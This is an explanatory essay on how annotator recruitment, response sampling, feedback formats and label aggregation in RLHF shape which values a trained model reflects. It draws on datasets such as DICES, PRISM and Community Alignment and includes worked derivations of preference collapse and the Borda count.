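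To address the problem of small numbers, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 annotators for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 judgments of each conversation, whereas most annotation projects have three to five.

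With that many judgments one can ask whether a group has a perspective of its own. High agreement inside the group doesn't establish this, because everybody else may agree too. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore measured two things. In-group cohesion is the agreement between pairs of annotators who both belong to the group. Cross-group cohesion is the agreement between pairs with one member inside the group and one outside. Both measures correct for the agreement that would arise by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The group association index is their ratio:

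$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{in-group cohesion}}{\text{cross-group cohesion}}$$

An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. If it is close to 1, group membership doesn't help explain the disagreement. An index below 1 means that members agree with outsiders more than with one another, so the label probably covers people who see the matter differently. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and checked how often random groups produced a result as extreme.

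| Group in DICES | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Latina women agreed with one another most, but White men had the higher index because annotators outside their group agreed with them less. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. White annotators as a whole showed no distinct perspective, since the women did not share the men's. Neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own. The evidence about particular groups is fairly weak, because only the White men's index was still significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

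Prabhakaran and colleagues found a different pattern in a second data set, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions judged whether social media posts were offensive. Age mattered a good deal in these judgments. For example, annotators over 50 in the Chinese cultural sphere had an index of 2.2. A developer therefore can't recruit annotators for one task by the attributes that mattered in another.

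Toxicity and safety labels are also quite different from the preferences that RLHF mostly uses. For the PRISM data set, published in 2024, Kirk and colleagues collected such preferences from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. They also used the data to simulate how the choice of sample changes which people a model serves well.

Leaving people out of a sample changes a single collective choice only when the others are closely divided. Suppose a developer polls people to choose between two finished models, and 90 percent of a group making up 13 percent of the population prefer model A. If 45 percent of everyone else prefer A, it has 51 percent support overall, but a sample without the smaller group would choose B. If only 40 percent of everyone else prefer A, B wins with or without the smaller group. In either case, the developer has to ask the people left out to learn how badly the choice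 suits them.

### How far demographics stand in for values

All of this evidence is about groups, but developers hire individuals. Inferring what an individual does from what their group does on average is called the ecological fallacy. Even if White annotators label African American English as toxic more often than others do, a given White annotator may not.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership helps predict individual labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The baseline model learned each annotator's habits separately, on top of a shared language model. A second model added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components but sorted annotators into random groups, to check whether a larger model would do better regardless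 of demographics.

Using the real demographic groups did not help predict annotators' labels. Predictions of women's labels scored 62.23 out of 100 at baseline, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with random groups, and none of the differences in the study was statistically significant. This was a demanding test, though, because the baseline already used about 20 labels from each annotator, and demographics should be most useful when a developer knows nothing else about a person.

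In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five American data sets, including DICES, with a total of 2,614 annotators. They trained a Llama 3 model, with the kind of scoring layer used in reward models, to predict each person's label. With each text, the model received no information about the annotator, their demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary identification number, or both the demographics and the number.

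When the model was tested on new texts labeled by annotators it had already seen, demographics improved its predictions slightly. The annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number did not improve them further. Demographics barely improved predictions for annotators the model had never seen.

That was puzzling, because a real link between demographics and labels should carry over to new people. Orlikowski and colleagues explained it by separating annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. Almost all the gains came from the unique cases. If a data set contains only one Asian man in his sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would. The model had used such descriptions to learn the habits of particular people, which is a reason to doubt simulated annotators built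 from a demographic description alone.

The 2025 results may not hold for every task. The paper mentions an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped and identification numbers did not. It also suggests that the model may have learned little because annotators' characteristics explain little of the variation in labels. Hu and Collier had found that they explained less than 10 percent of it in several data sets of this kind.

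Groups can differ widely even when membership explains only ten percent of the variance. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, equally large, think children owe their parents a home. Someone who knows only an annotator's group will guess her view correctly 60 percent of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. Group membership explains just 4 percent of the variance (the square of the 20-point gap), and even a split of 65 to 35 would raise that to only 9 percent. Yet a vote among 101 random members of each group would identify that group's majority view almost every time. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly conceded in 2023 that group attributes can still serve as base rates.

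The European results fit this reading. Wightman and colleagues found that country and 15 personal characteristics explained between 28 and 43 percent of the variation in how well a model matched individual respondents. That is far more than 10 percent, probably because each score averages over dozens of questions. Averaging tends to cancel out a person's quirks on single questions but not consistent differences between groups.

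So demographics are a reasonable way to check a pool for gaps, but a poor basis for choosing an individual to fill one. In the example, one member of the first group has only a 60 percent chance of holding its majority view, while the majority of a sample of 25 members has about an 85 percent chance of reflecting it. A developer who wants a group's perspective therefore needs a good number of its members. The developer should also record which annotator gave which label, since that record predicted behaviour better than anything else in these experiments.

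It could also ask about values directly. The 2025 paper cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. For questions like the one about the father, a recruiter might ask candidates what adult children owe their parents and hire people with different answers. This works for a diverse pool, but in a representative pool the recruiter would be fixing in advance the split that the developer wants to measure. The developer could correct for this by weighting the labels if it knew the true shares from a separate survey.

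### Assigning annotators to items

A well-chosen pool can still leave a group out of most decisions, because each item goes to only a few annotators. African Americans made up 13.4 percent of the US population at the time of the study by Goyal and colleagues. Take a group of 13 percent, a pool that represents it exactly, and three annotators drawn at random for each item. Then

$$P(\text{no member})=0.87^3\approx 0.66$$

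$$P(\text{at least two members})=3(0.13)^2(0.87)+0.13^3\approx 0.05$$

The group supplies 13 percent of the labels, but two thirds of the items have no judgment from it, and its members form a majority on only 5 percent of items. If they always disagreed with everybody else and the developer took a majority vote on each item, they would decide only that 5 percent of the results. Fitting one reward model to all the labels reduces the group's influence less, because the group keeps its 13 percent share of the labels and the model can apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones.

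A developer can change the number of annotators per item, the make-up of the pool or the way it assigns people:

| Method | Labels per item | Items with no member | Items where the group has a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, group is 13% of the pool | 3 | 66% | 5% |
| Random draw, group is 13% of the pool | 5 | 50% | 2% |
| Random draw, group is 13% of the pool | 11 | 22% | 0.1% |
| Oversampling, group is a third of the pool | 3 | 30% | 26% |
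| Quota of one member per item | 3 | 0% | 0% |

With more annotators per item, at least one member of the group is more likely to see each item, but it takes 22 annotators to achieve this on 95 percent of items. The group is also less likely to have a majority, because a larger random sample looks more like the population. More labels therefore reduce a minority's influence under a majority vote, and they help only if the developer uses the full split of votes.

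Oversampling is cheaper, but the labels then need reweighting. If the group supplies a third of them, the developer has to weight each of its labels by 0.39 and every other label by about 1.3 to recover the population average. This measures the group's views more precisely without giving them extra weight. The developer can instead leave the labels unweighted to give the group more influence on purpose, but that needs the same kind of justification as unequal votes.

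A quota ensures that a member of the group labels every item. With three annotators per item, though, the other two can outvote that member whenever they agree, so a majority rule can still keep the group's view out of the final labels entirely. The quota also gives members more work. A pool of 40, about the size of OpenAI's, would contain five members, and each would have to label a fifth of the entire data set, over three times as much as anyone else. The group's recorded view would be the view of those five people. And with only one member per item, nobody could measure whether members of the group agree with each other. The eight-region data set that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed avoided this with a quota of at least three annotators from every region on every item, which required 24 or more labels per item.

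Developers could save money by using quotas only where they matter. Goyal and colleagues recommend sending comments that mention a group to annotators from that group. In their data, 71 percent of the comments on which the pools strongly disagreed mentioned an identity, compared with about 49 percent of those on which the pools' averages were the same. The recommendation would therefore miss 29 percent of the strong disagreements. It is even harder to apply to the question about the father, which mentions no group, though people's answers may well depend on their religion or where their parents grew up.

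All these methods get harder when a developer combines several attributes. Suppose a representative pool of 1,000 has 130 members of the group, half of them women, a fifth of those women over 65, and a third of those with a degree. That leaves about four people. If three annotators are drawn at random for each item, one of the four would be among them on about 1 percent of items. A description that fits so few people almost identifies them, as it did in the 2025 experiment, and the developer can't separate the group's views from those of four individuals.

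DICES planned to recruit ten annotators for each of 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. After recruitment and the removal of careless annotators, the final pool had 12 Asian millennials and two White millennials. Prabhakaran and colleagues judged some of the combinations too small to test, so they could not say whether age matters within a racial group.

It isn't obvious how much crossing a developer needs. DICES had to cross race and gender to reveal that White men and White women judged safety differently. But in the European data, adding up the separate effects of the 15 characteristics gave predictions nearly as good as letting them interact. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest running a pilot in which a broad pool labels the same items, then recruiting by the attributes that turn out to matter. The pilot has to be small because a broad pool makes many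 judgments per item. DICES needed 36,400 judgments for its 350 conversations, enough to cover about 12,000 conversations with three annotators each.

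## Collecting judgments so that disagreement can be seen

A developer can recruit annotators from both sides of the father's question and still learn nothing about their disagreement. Suppose the two responses they compare both tell the daughter to decide for herself, one in long paragraphs and the other in a short list. An annotator who thinks children owe their parents a home can't express that view by choosing between them. If she picks the list because she minds it less, her label is added to the training set as a preference for lists.

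### Responses that are too alike

Developers usually get the responses by sampling several times from one language model, or from a few. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether this gives people enough to choose from. They prepared three responses to each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. One response was balanced, and the other two leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values. For most prompts, the scale was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first.

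The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among the three prepared responses and an ordinary response from the Llama 3.3 model. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used GPT-4o to place each answer on the same scales.

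In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced response but spread in every direction. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the models' range, even though the researchers defined that range broadly, counting everyone who scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. This figure is rough because each person made only about seven choices on each scale, and someone choosing at random would often land well away from the middle. But all 21 models lean the same way, which chance can't explain.

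Annotators rarely see more than four responses at a time. When the researchers sampled four responses from the same model, the set contained a traditional response for only 15 percent of prompts and a survival response for 30 percent, averaged over the models. If all prompts were alike, the first figure would mean that each sample has about a 4 percent chance of being traditional, since

$$1-(1-0.04)^4\approx 0.15$$

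At that rate, a developer would have to show each annotator about 23 responses to include a traditional one 60 percent of the time.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues reached 60 percent with four responses by asking one model to write all four together, instead of sampling four times. They asked for responses "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely in the set. The share of sets with a survival response rose to 53 percent.

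They then tested whether the difference matters for training, using prompts from the PRISM data set. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always prefers the response closer to a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. When they sampled the responses independently, fine-tuning barely moved the models towards the value, and the trained models beat the originals only about half the time. It made little difference whether the responses came from one model or 21. When they instead told a single model to vary its responses, the trained models won about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

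GPT-4o was both the annotator and the judge of the results, and it focused on a single value more than any person would, so the gain might be smaller with a pool of human annotators. But the experiment shows that the change in responses caused the gain, because the prompts, the annotator and the training methods stayed the same. Neither a wider pool nor a fairer aggregation rule would have helped much when the responses barely differed on the value in question.

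The remedy is incomplete, since 40 percent of the sets still had no traditional response. The traditional responses a model writes may also be caricatures of what religious people would write. Asking some annotators to write their own responses would be a slower but useful check.

### Choosing, rating and accepting

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators picked one response out of four. This forced choice is quick, but it doesn't record whether they objected to the other three.

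Suppose six of ten annotators choose the response that helps the daughter refuse, and four choose the one about duty. All ten might be content with either response, or each side might find the other's response unacceptable. The record is six to four in both cases, so a Borda score, which uses only win rates, can't distinguish them. If annotators could accept or reject each response separately, the first case would produce ten acceptances for each response, and the second would produce six for the response that helps her refuse and four for the one about duty.

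Judging each response separately also makes compromises easier to find. All ten annotators might accept a response that explains both views, even if it is nobody's favourite. If they had to choose one of three responses, it would get no votes. But an annotator who accepts two responses can't show that she much prefers one.

Graded ratings let her do both, but people use scales differently, so one annotator's 3 may mean the same as another's 4. In HelpSteer2, one of the two data sets in which annotators disagreed so often, three to five annotators rate each response from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing each annotator's own ratings of the two responses. It treats a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. In MultiPref, the other data set, four annotators compare the two responses directly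 and report whether their preference is slight or significant.

Setting aside cases where everyone's preference was slight or a tie, annotators diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. But annotators significantly preferred opposite responses less often in MultiPref, on 11 percent of pairs compared with 15 percent in HelpSteer2. The prompts and annotators also differed, so the format may not be the cause. Still, recording only the winners would have hidden the difference between mild and strong disagreements and made MultiPref look like the more divided data set.

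Xu and colleagues warn that direct comparisons tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, and they recommend collecting several kinds of feedback. These may conflict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recall a classic psychological finding that people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher. The format can therefore change the judgment itself, as well as how much of it the developer records. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* found that the choice of scale also affects the trained model. Including an "unsure" option matters too, because people with no opinion will often supply one when asked, and survey results shift dramatically once "I don't know" is among the answers.

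### How much agreement a single winner hides

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) used separate accept-or-reject judgments to study disagreement in Malaysia. They chose the country because its ethnic, religious and regional communities often interpret the same question differently. Their first example is the date of independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which then included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was not formed until 1963. A developer who accepts only one date as correct loses an answer that makes sense in another part of the country.

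The researchers collected posts and podcast material from Malaysian online platforms and used a language model to turn recurring topics into prompts. To get varied responses, they asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to agree with the position in each prompt, GPT-5-Nano to disagree, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to weigh both sides. For each prompt, three participants marked every response as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. They could accept any number of the three responses, including none.

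After quality checks, 20 participants and 107 prompts remained. The participants included nine Chinese, five Malay and two Indian Malaysians and four members of indigenous groups from Sabah and Sarawak. Fifteen were women, and fifteen had a university degree. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the prompt's three participants. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. Chua and colleagues call these others hidden consensus and argue that a diverse pool of participants doesn't solve the problem, because the aggregation rule still discards them.

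The 79 percent is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 percent, and so high a rate would produce many shared acceptances by chance. Chua and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the calculation here is not theirs. Suppose each participant had accepted each response with probability p = 0.649, regardless of its content and of what anyone else did. The probability q that at least two of three participants accept a given response is

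$$q=3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 0.717$$

and the probability that at least two of the three responses reach that threshold is

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3\approx 0.805$$

Independent judgments would therefore give about 86 such prompts, and the study found 85. The same assumption comes close to the paper's other counts:

| Among 107 prompts | Observed | Expected from independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three responses with majority support | 85 | 86 |
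| One response with majority support | 21 | 18 |
| No response with majority support | 1 | 2 |
| Two or three responses that everyone accepted | 23 | 20 |
| A tie for the most accepted response | 44 | 49 |

Ties may also explain why response A won most often when the researchers kept one winner per prompt. A won 57 times, B 36 and C 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. The researchers take this as evidence that choosing one winner distorts the pattern of support. But if every response were equally likely to be accepted, each judgment were independent, and every tie went to the earlier letter, A would win about 56 times, B 31 and C 19.

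Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants accepted everything. They found no correlation between how many responses a participant accepted and how often those responses also had majority support. This doesn't rule out the possibility, because someone who accepted responses at random would show no correlation either. Whether a randomly accepted response reaches a majority depends only on the other two participants.

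These results don't show that the participants answered at random. With so few prompts, anything from about 78 to 94 would be compatible with chance, so the data could still contain real patterns. People may have thought carefully and found most of the responses reasonable. The responses may also have been too alike, since the researchers report that the models sometimes drifted towards hedged positions, particularly on sensitive prompts, whatever their assigned stance. The study does establish that picking one winner discards much of what people accept, since more than half of the 625 acceptances went to responses that did not win. But the 79 percent figure is not evidence that the discarded responses reflect distinct cultural outlooks.

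The paper's evidence for that comes from participants' written reasons. In one example, a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, the winning response gave pragmatic advice. Two participants also accepted a response that balanced moral principle against career obligations. In another example, the discarded response interpreted a village proverb as a gentle cultural invitation rather than a personal insult. The proverb is better evidence because interpreting it that way takes local knowledge, whereas people from any community might value balance and realism.

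The researchers chose four such examples as illustrations, and in all four, every participant had accepted the winning response too. Keeping only the winner would have made the model's responses somewhat less varied, but none of those participants would have been left with an answer they rejected. A stronger test would look for responses that members of one community regularly accept and members of another regularly reject. The researchers couldn't run that test with three randomly assigned participants per prompt.

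### Disagreement about length, format and unclear requests

Even when annotators plainly disagree, their values may not be the reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read through samples of the divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
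|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

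The most common cause of disagreement in both data sets was the length of the responses. When one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Annotators also disagreed when a request could fairly be read in more than one way. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it imitated the server's command line.

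The researchers inferred the causes from the text, so the categories are their own interpretation, and they agreed only moderately with one another on new examples. Both data sets also consist mostly of ordinary requests. A collection of questions like the one about the father would contain more disagreement over values. But a developer who measures pluralism by counting disagreements will mostly be counting differences in taste about length and layout. Those tastes are worth serving, perhaps through a setting that lets users choose shorter answers, but they don't raise the question of fairness between moral outlooks, which is what concerns people who defend minority views.

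Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that reward models barely distinguish pairs of responses that annotators disagree about from pairs they agree about. They trained one on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict ratings from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite responses. Developers therefore need the annotation records to find out why annotators disagreed.

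The cause of a disagreement matters because different causes need different remedies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement about safety. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for example by labelling a whole conversation when the developer wanted a judgment of the model's reply alone, and they need better training and quality checks. Some disagree because the policy is vague, as when a ban on offensive language leaves unclear whether an educational quotation counts, and the developer can rewrite it. Others understand the policy but hold different values, so the developer has to decide how to accommodate them. The last two sources are hard to separate, because whoever clarifies a rule about offensive quotations also decides whose view of offence the model will follow.

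### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Carelessness and uncertainty are easier to detect when the same person judges the same item more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, where participants scored responses out of 100. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

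The researchers interpret these cases differently. Few people have a settled opinion about a routine greeting, so the first participant probably gave numbers because the form required them. The second may have been torn between admiring the answer's balance and resenting its evasiveness. A person who would choose one response three times out of four still has a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it but should not treat a single answer from that person as a fixed value.

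In the PluriHarms data set, 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. When two prompts made the same request in different words, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The 17 percent figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

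The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. For this analysis the researchers did not use repeated or reworded items. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings:

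$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the same size}}$$

They then drew groups of five annotators from the whole pool, the more consistent half, and the less consistent half, and compared the groups' majority verdicts.

The headline figure of 18.6 percent may add two separate comparisons together. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed verdict when only consistent annotators voted, and 11 when only inconsistent ones did. The total of 28 would be nearly 19 percent of a set of 150 prompts. If the figure does combine the two, removing the inconsistent annotators reverses only about 11 percent of verdicts.

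The more serious difficulty is how the measure defines consistency. An annotator who rates every prompt about privacy at 80 counts as consistent, while one who gives 10 to a question about privacy law and 95 to a request for help in stalking someone counts as inconsistent, though she may be the more careful annotator. The consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that unstable judgments make the result more permissive. The difference could equally mean that the filter removes people with more permissive views, in which case a quality check would narrow the range of values in the pool. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

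### Records to keep

Showing annotators some items twice would measure their consistency more fairly and show how much of their disagreement comes from differences between people. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If each contractor would repeat their own answer 80 percent of the time when asked again, two people with identical views and the same consistency would still disagree on 20 percent of items. Differences between people would then account for only 7 points of the 27 percent disagreement.

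Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before the repeat. On a job of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also advise collecting 15 to 20 repeats from an annotator before judging that person's reliability. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so repeating 5 percent would give only about three repeats. A developer whose many annotators each do a little work can therefore use repeats to estimate the reliability of the whole pool, but not to decide whom to exclude.

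The developer should keep every annotator's label as a separate record, including ties and "unsure" answers. HelpSteer2 first published only average scores and left out the examples with the most disagreement. It later released the individual ratings, which made the analysis of its divided pairs possible. Community Alignment also keeps its labels separate, and at least ten people judged the same set of responses for 2,582 of its prompts. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so nobody can use it to compare two people's judgments of the same responses.

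Each label also needs an identifier that links it to the annotator's other labels, but not to a name. Suppose ten annotators judge 100 items and the vote is nine to one every time. The dissenter may be the same person on all 100 items, or each annotator may dissent on ten. Without identifiers the two data sets look the same, but in the first the majority overrules the same person every time, while in the second the dissents may be only occasional slips.

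Annotators' reasons help to interpret those patterns. Annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of Community Alignment's comparisons, and staff reviewed the explanations as a quality check. An explanation can show whether an annotator rejected the response about the father for its length or for its view of family duty. But Oesterling and colleagues caution that collecting reasons is costly and that people often can't report accurately why they made a decision. They instead fit a simple model to each annotator's labels to find which features of a text, such as a mention of weapons, lead that person to call it unsafe. A developer who has both the explanations and the fitted models can compare them. If an annotator says she objects to disrespect for parents but her labels follow the length of the response, the labels are the better guide to what a language model will learn from her.

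## Combining the judgments into one score

Even if a developer recruits annotators with different views, shows them responses that really differ and keeps every label, it must still combine those labels into a single score for each response to train the model. The way it calculates that score explains why a more varied pool of annotators sometimes barely changes the model and sometimes reverses its answer.

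### From a split vote to a nearly fixed answer

Let A be the response that helps the daughter refuse, and B the one that tells her children owe their parents a home. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that an annotator prefers A as

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training chooses the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If a share p of the labels favour A, and d is the gap r_A − r_B, it minimizes

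$$L(d)=-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this function is σ(d) − p, so the minimum is where σ(d) equals p. The gap d is then log(p/(1−p)), which for a 60 percent share is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Anyone who knows the gap can still work out that 60 percent of the labels favoured A.

The next step uses that gap to train the language model, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every response y, which gives

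$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Putting the two steps together,

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β and multiplies them by the starting model's odds. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give response A or B, and annotators prefer A six to four. When β is 1, training produces the same six-to-four split. When β is 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the ideal model gives A 98.3 percent of the time. At OpenAI's β of 0.02, it would give B about once in 640 million answers.

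Researchers call this concentration "preference collapse." Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it also magnifies mistakes, since a small error in the scores can shift a lot of probability. The starting model can partly offset the collapse. If A had a 1 percent chance before training, a 60 percent vote for A at a β of 0.1 would raise that to 37 percent, and the model would still usually give the response that most annotators rejected.

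Collapse can be useful. If the responses differ on what the law requires, and 60 percent of a large pool of independent annotators pick the correct one, a model that gives the correct response 98 percent of the time is more useful than one that repeats the annotators' mistakes 40 percent of the time.

On the question about the father, collapse nearly eliminates a view that 40 percent of the pool holds. But matching the split gives fewer users the response they prefer. Suppose users divide 60 to 40 like the annotators, and the model can't tell which user is which. At a β of 1, a user's chance of getting the response she prefers is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. At a β of 0.1, it is nearly 60 percent, but the chance for a user in the minority falls from 40 percent to 1.7 percent. Developers usually train on all prompts with the same β, so they can't use β to get firm answers on facts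 and proportional ones on values.

### When a better pool changes the answer

Suppose that 60 percent of the population prefers A and that the two responses start out equally likely. This is how often the ideal trained model would give A with different pools:

| Share of the pool preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
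| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

With β at 0.1, a pool in which 70 percent prefer A produces a model that gives B 0.02 percent of the time. If the developer recruits more annotators until the pool matches the population, in which 40 percent prefer B, the model gives B 1.7 percent of the time. That is about 80 times as often, but still far below 40 percent. With either pool, somebody who asked the question ten times would probably get A every time.

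A pool that errs in the other direction distorts the model's answers much more. If only 45 percent of its members prefer A, the model gives A 12 percent of the time, and correcting the pool raises that to 98 percent. So when β is low, a skew in the pool matters little unless it changes which answer the majority prefers. When β is 1, correcting the pool by one percentage point changes how often the model gives A by one point.

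A small pool can also have a different majority from the population by chance. If 40 random members of this population judged the pair, the chance that most would prefer B is about 7 percent. If the population were split 55 to 45, the chance would be about 21 percent. Careful recruitment therefore matters most on questions that divide people almost evenly, though a developer may not know in advance which those are.

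### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With two responses, the one that more annotators prefer gets the higher score. With three or more, a response that most annotators prefer to another can still score lower than it, because the scores follow each response's average win rate against the others.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves this result for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. For one prompt, let the developer draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution D, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is

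$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

As before, the slope of the loss must be zero at the best fit. For each response y, this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]=\mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is its actual win rate. Let f(t) be the predicted win rate of a response with score t, so that f(r(y)) equals Borda(y) for every y. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so f is increasing. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

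The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also depends on how the developer samples the pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* assumes that every pair is equally likely. Halpern and colleagues' version allows some responses to appear more often than others, but the two responses in a pair must still be drawn independently.

Now add a third response about the father. A still helps the daughter refuse, B now explains both views and leaves the decision to her, and C tells her that children owe their parents a home. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank them A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. If every pair is equally common, the results are:

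| Response | Ranked first by | Borda score | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helps her refuse | 60% | 0.6 | 38% | 5% |
| B: explains both views | 40% | 0.7 | 51% | 95% |
| C: children owe a home | 0% | 0.2 | 11% | almost 0% |

A beats B and C 60 percent of the time each, so its Borda score is 0.6. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so its score is the average, 0.7. The trained model therefore favours B, a compromise that nobody ranks last, even though a majority ranks A first.

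The fitted scores imply that 42 percent of annotators would choose A over B, but 60 percent do. The scores are wrong because a single scale can't reproduce all three results at once.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over narrower, stronger support. That is attractive for a model that serves people with conflicting values. The usual objection is that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

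The same annotators produce a model that favours B if the developer trains on their individual labels, but A if the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so the merged data set lists A as the winner of all its comparisons. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems merge labels this way, and that the scores then rank responses by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule.

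### How a third response changes the winner

If the developer had never shown annotators C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40, and a model trained with a β of 0.1 would give A 98 percent of the time. Including C reduces that to 5 percent, even though every annotator still has the same preference between A and B.

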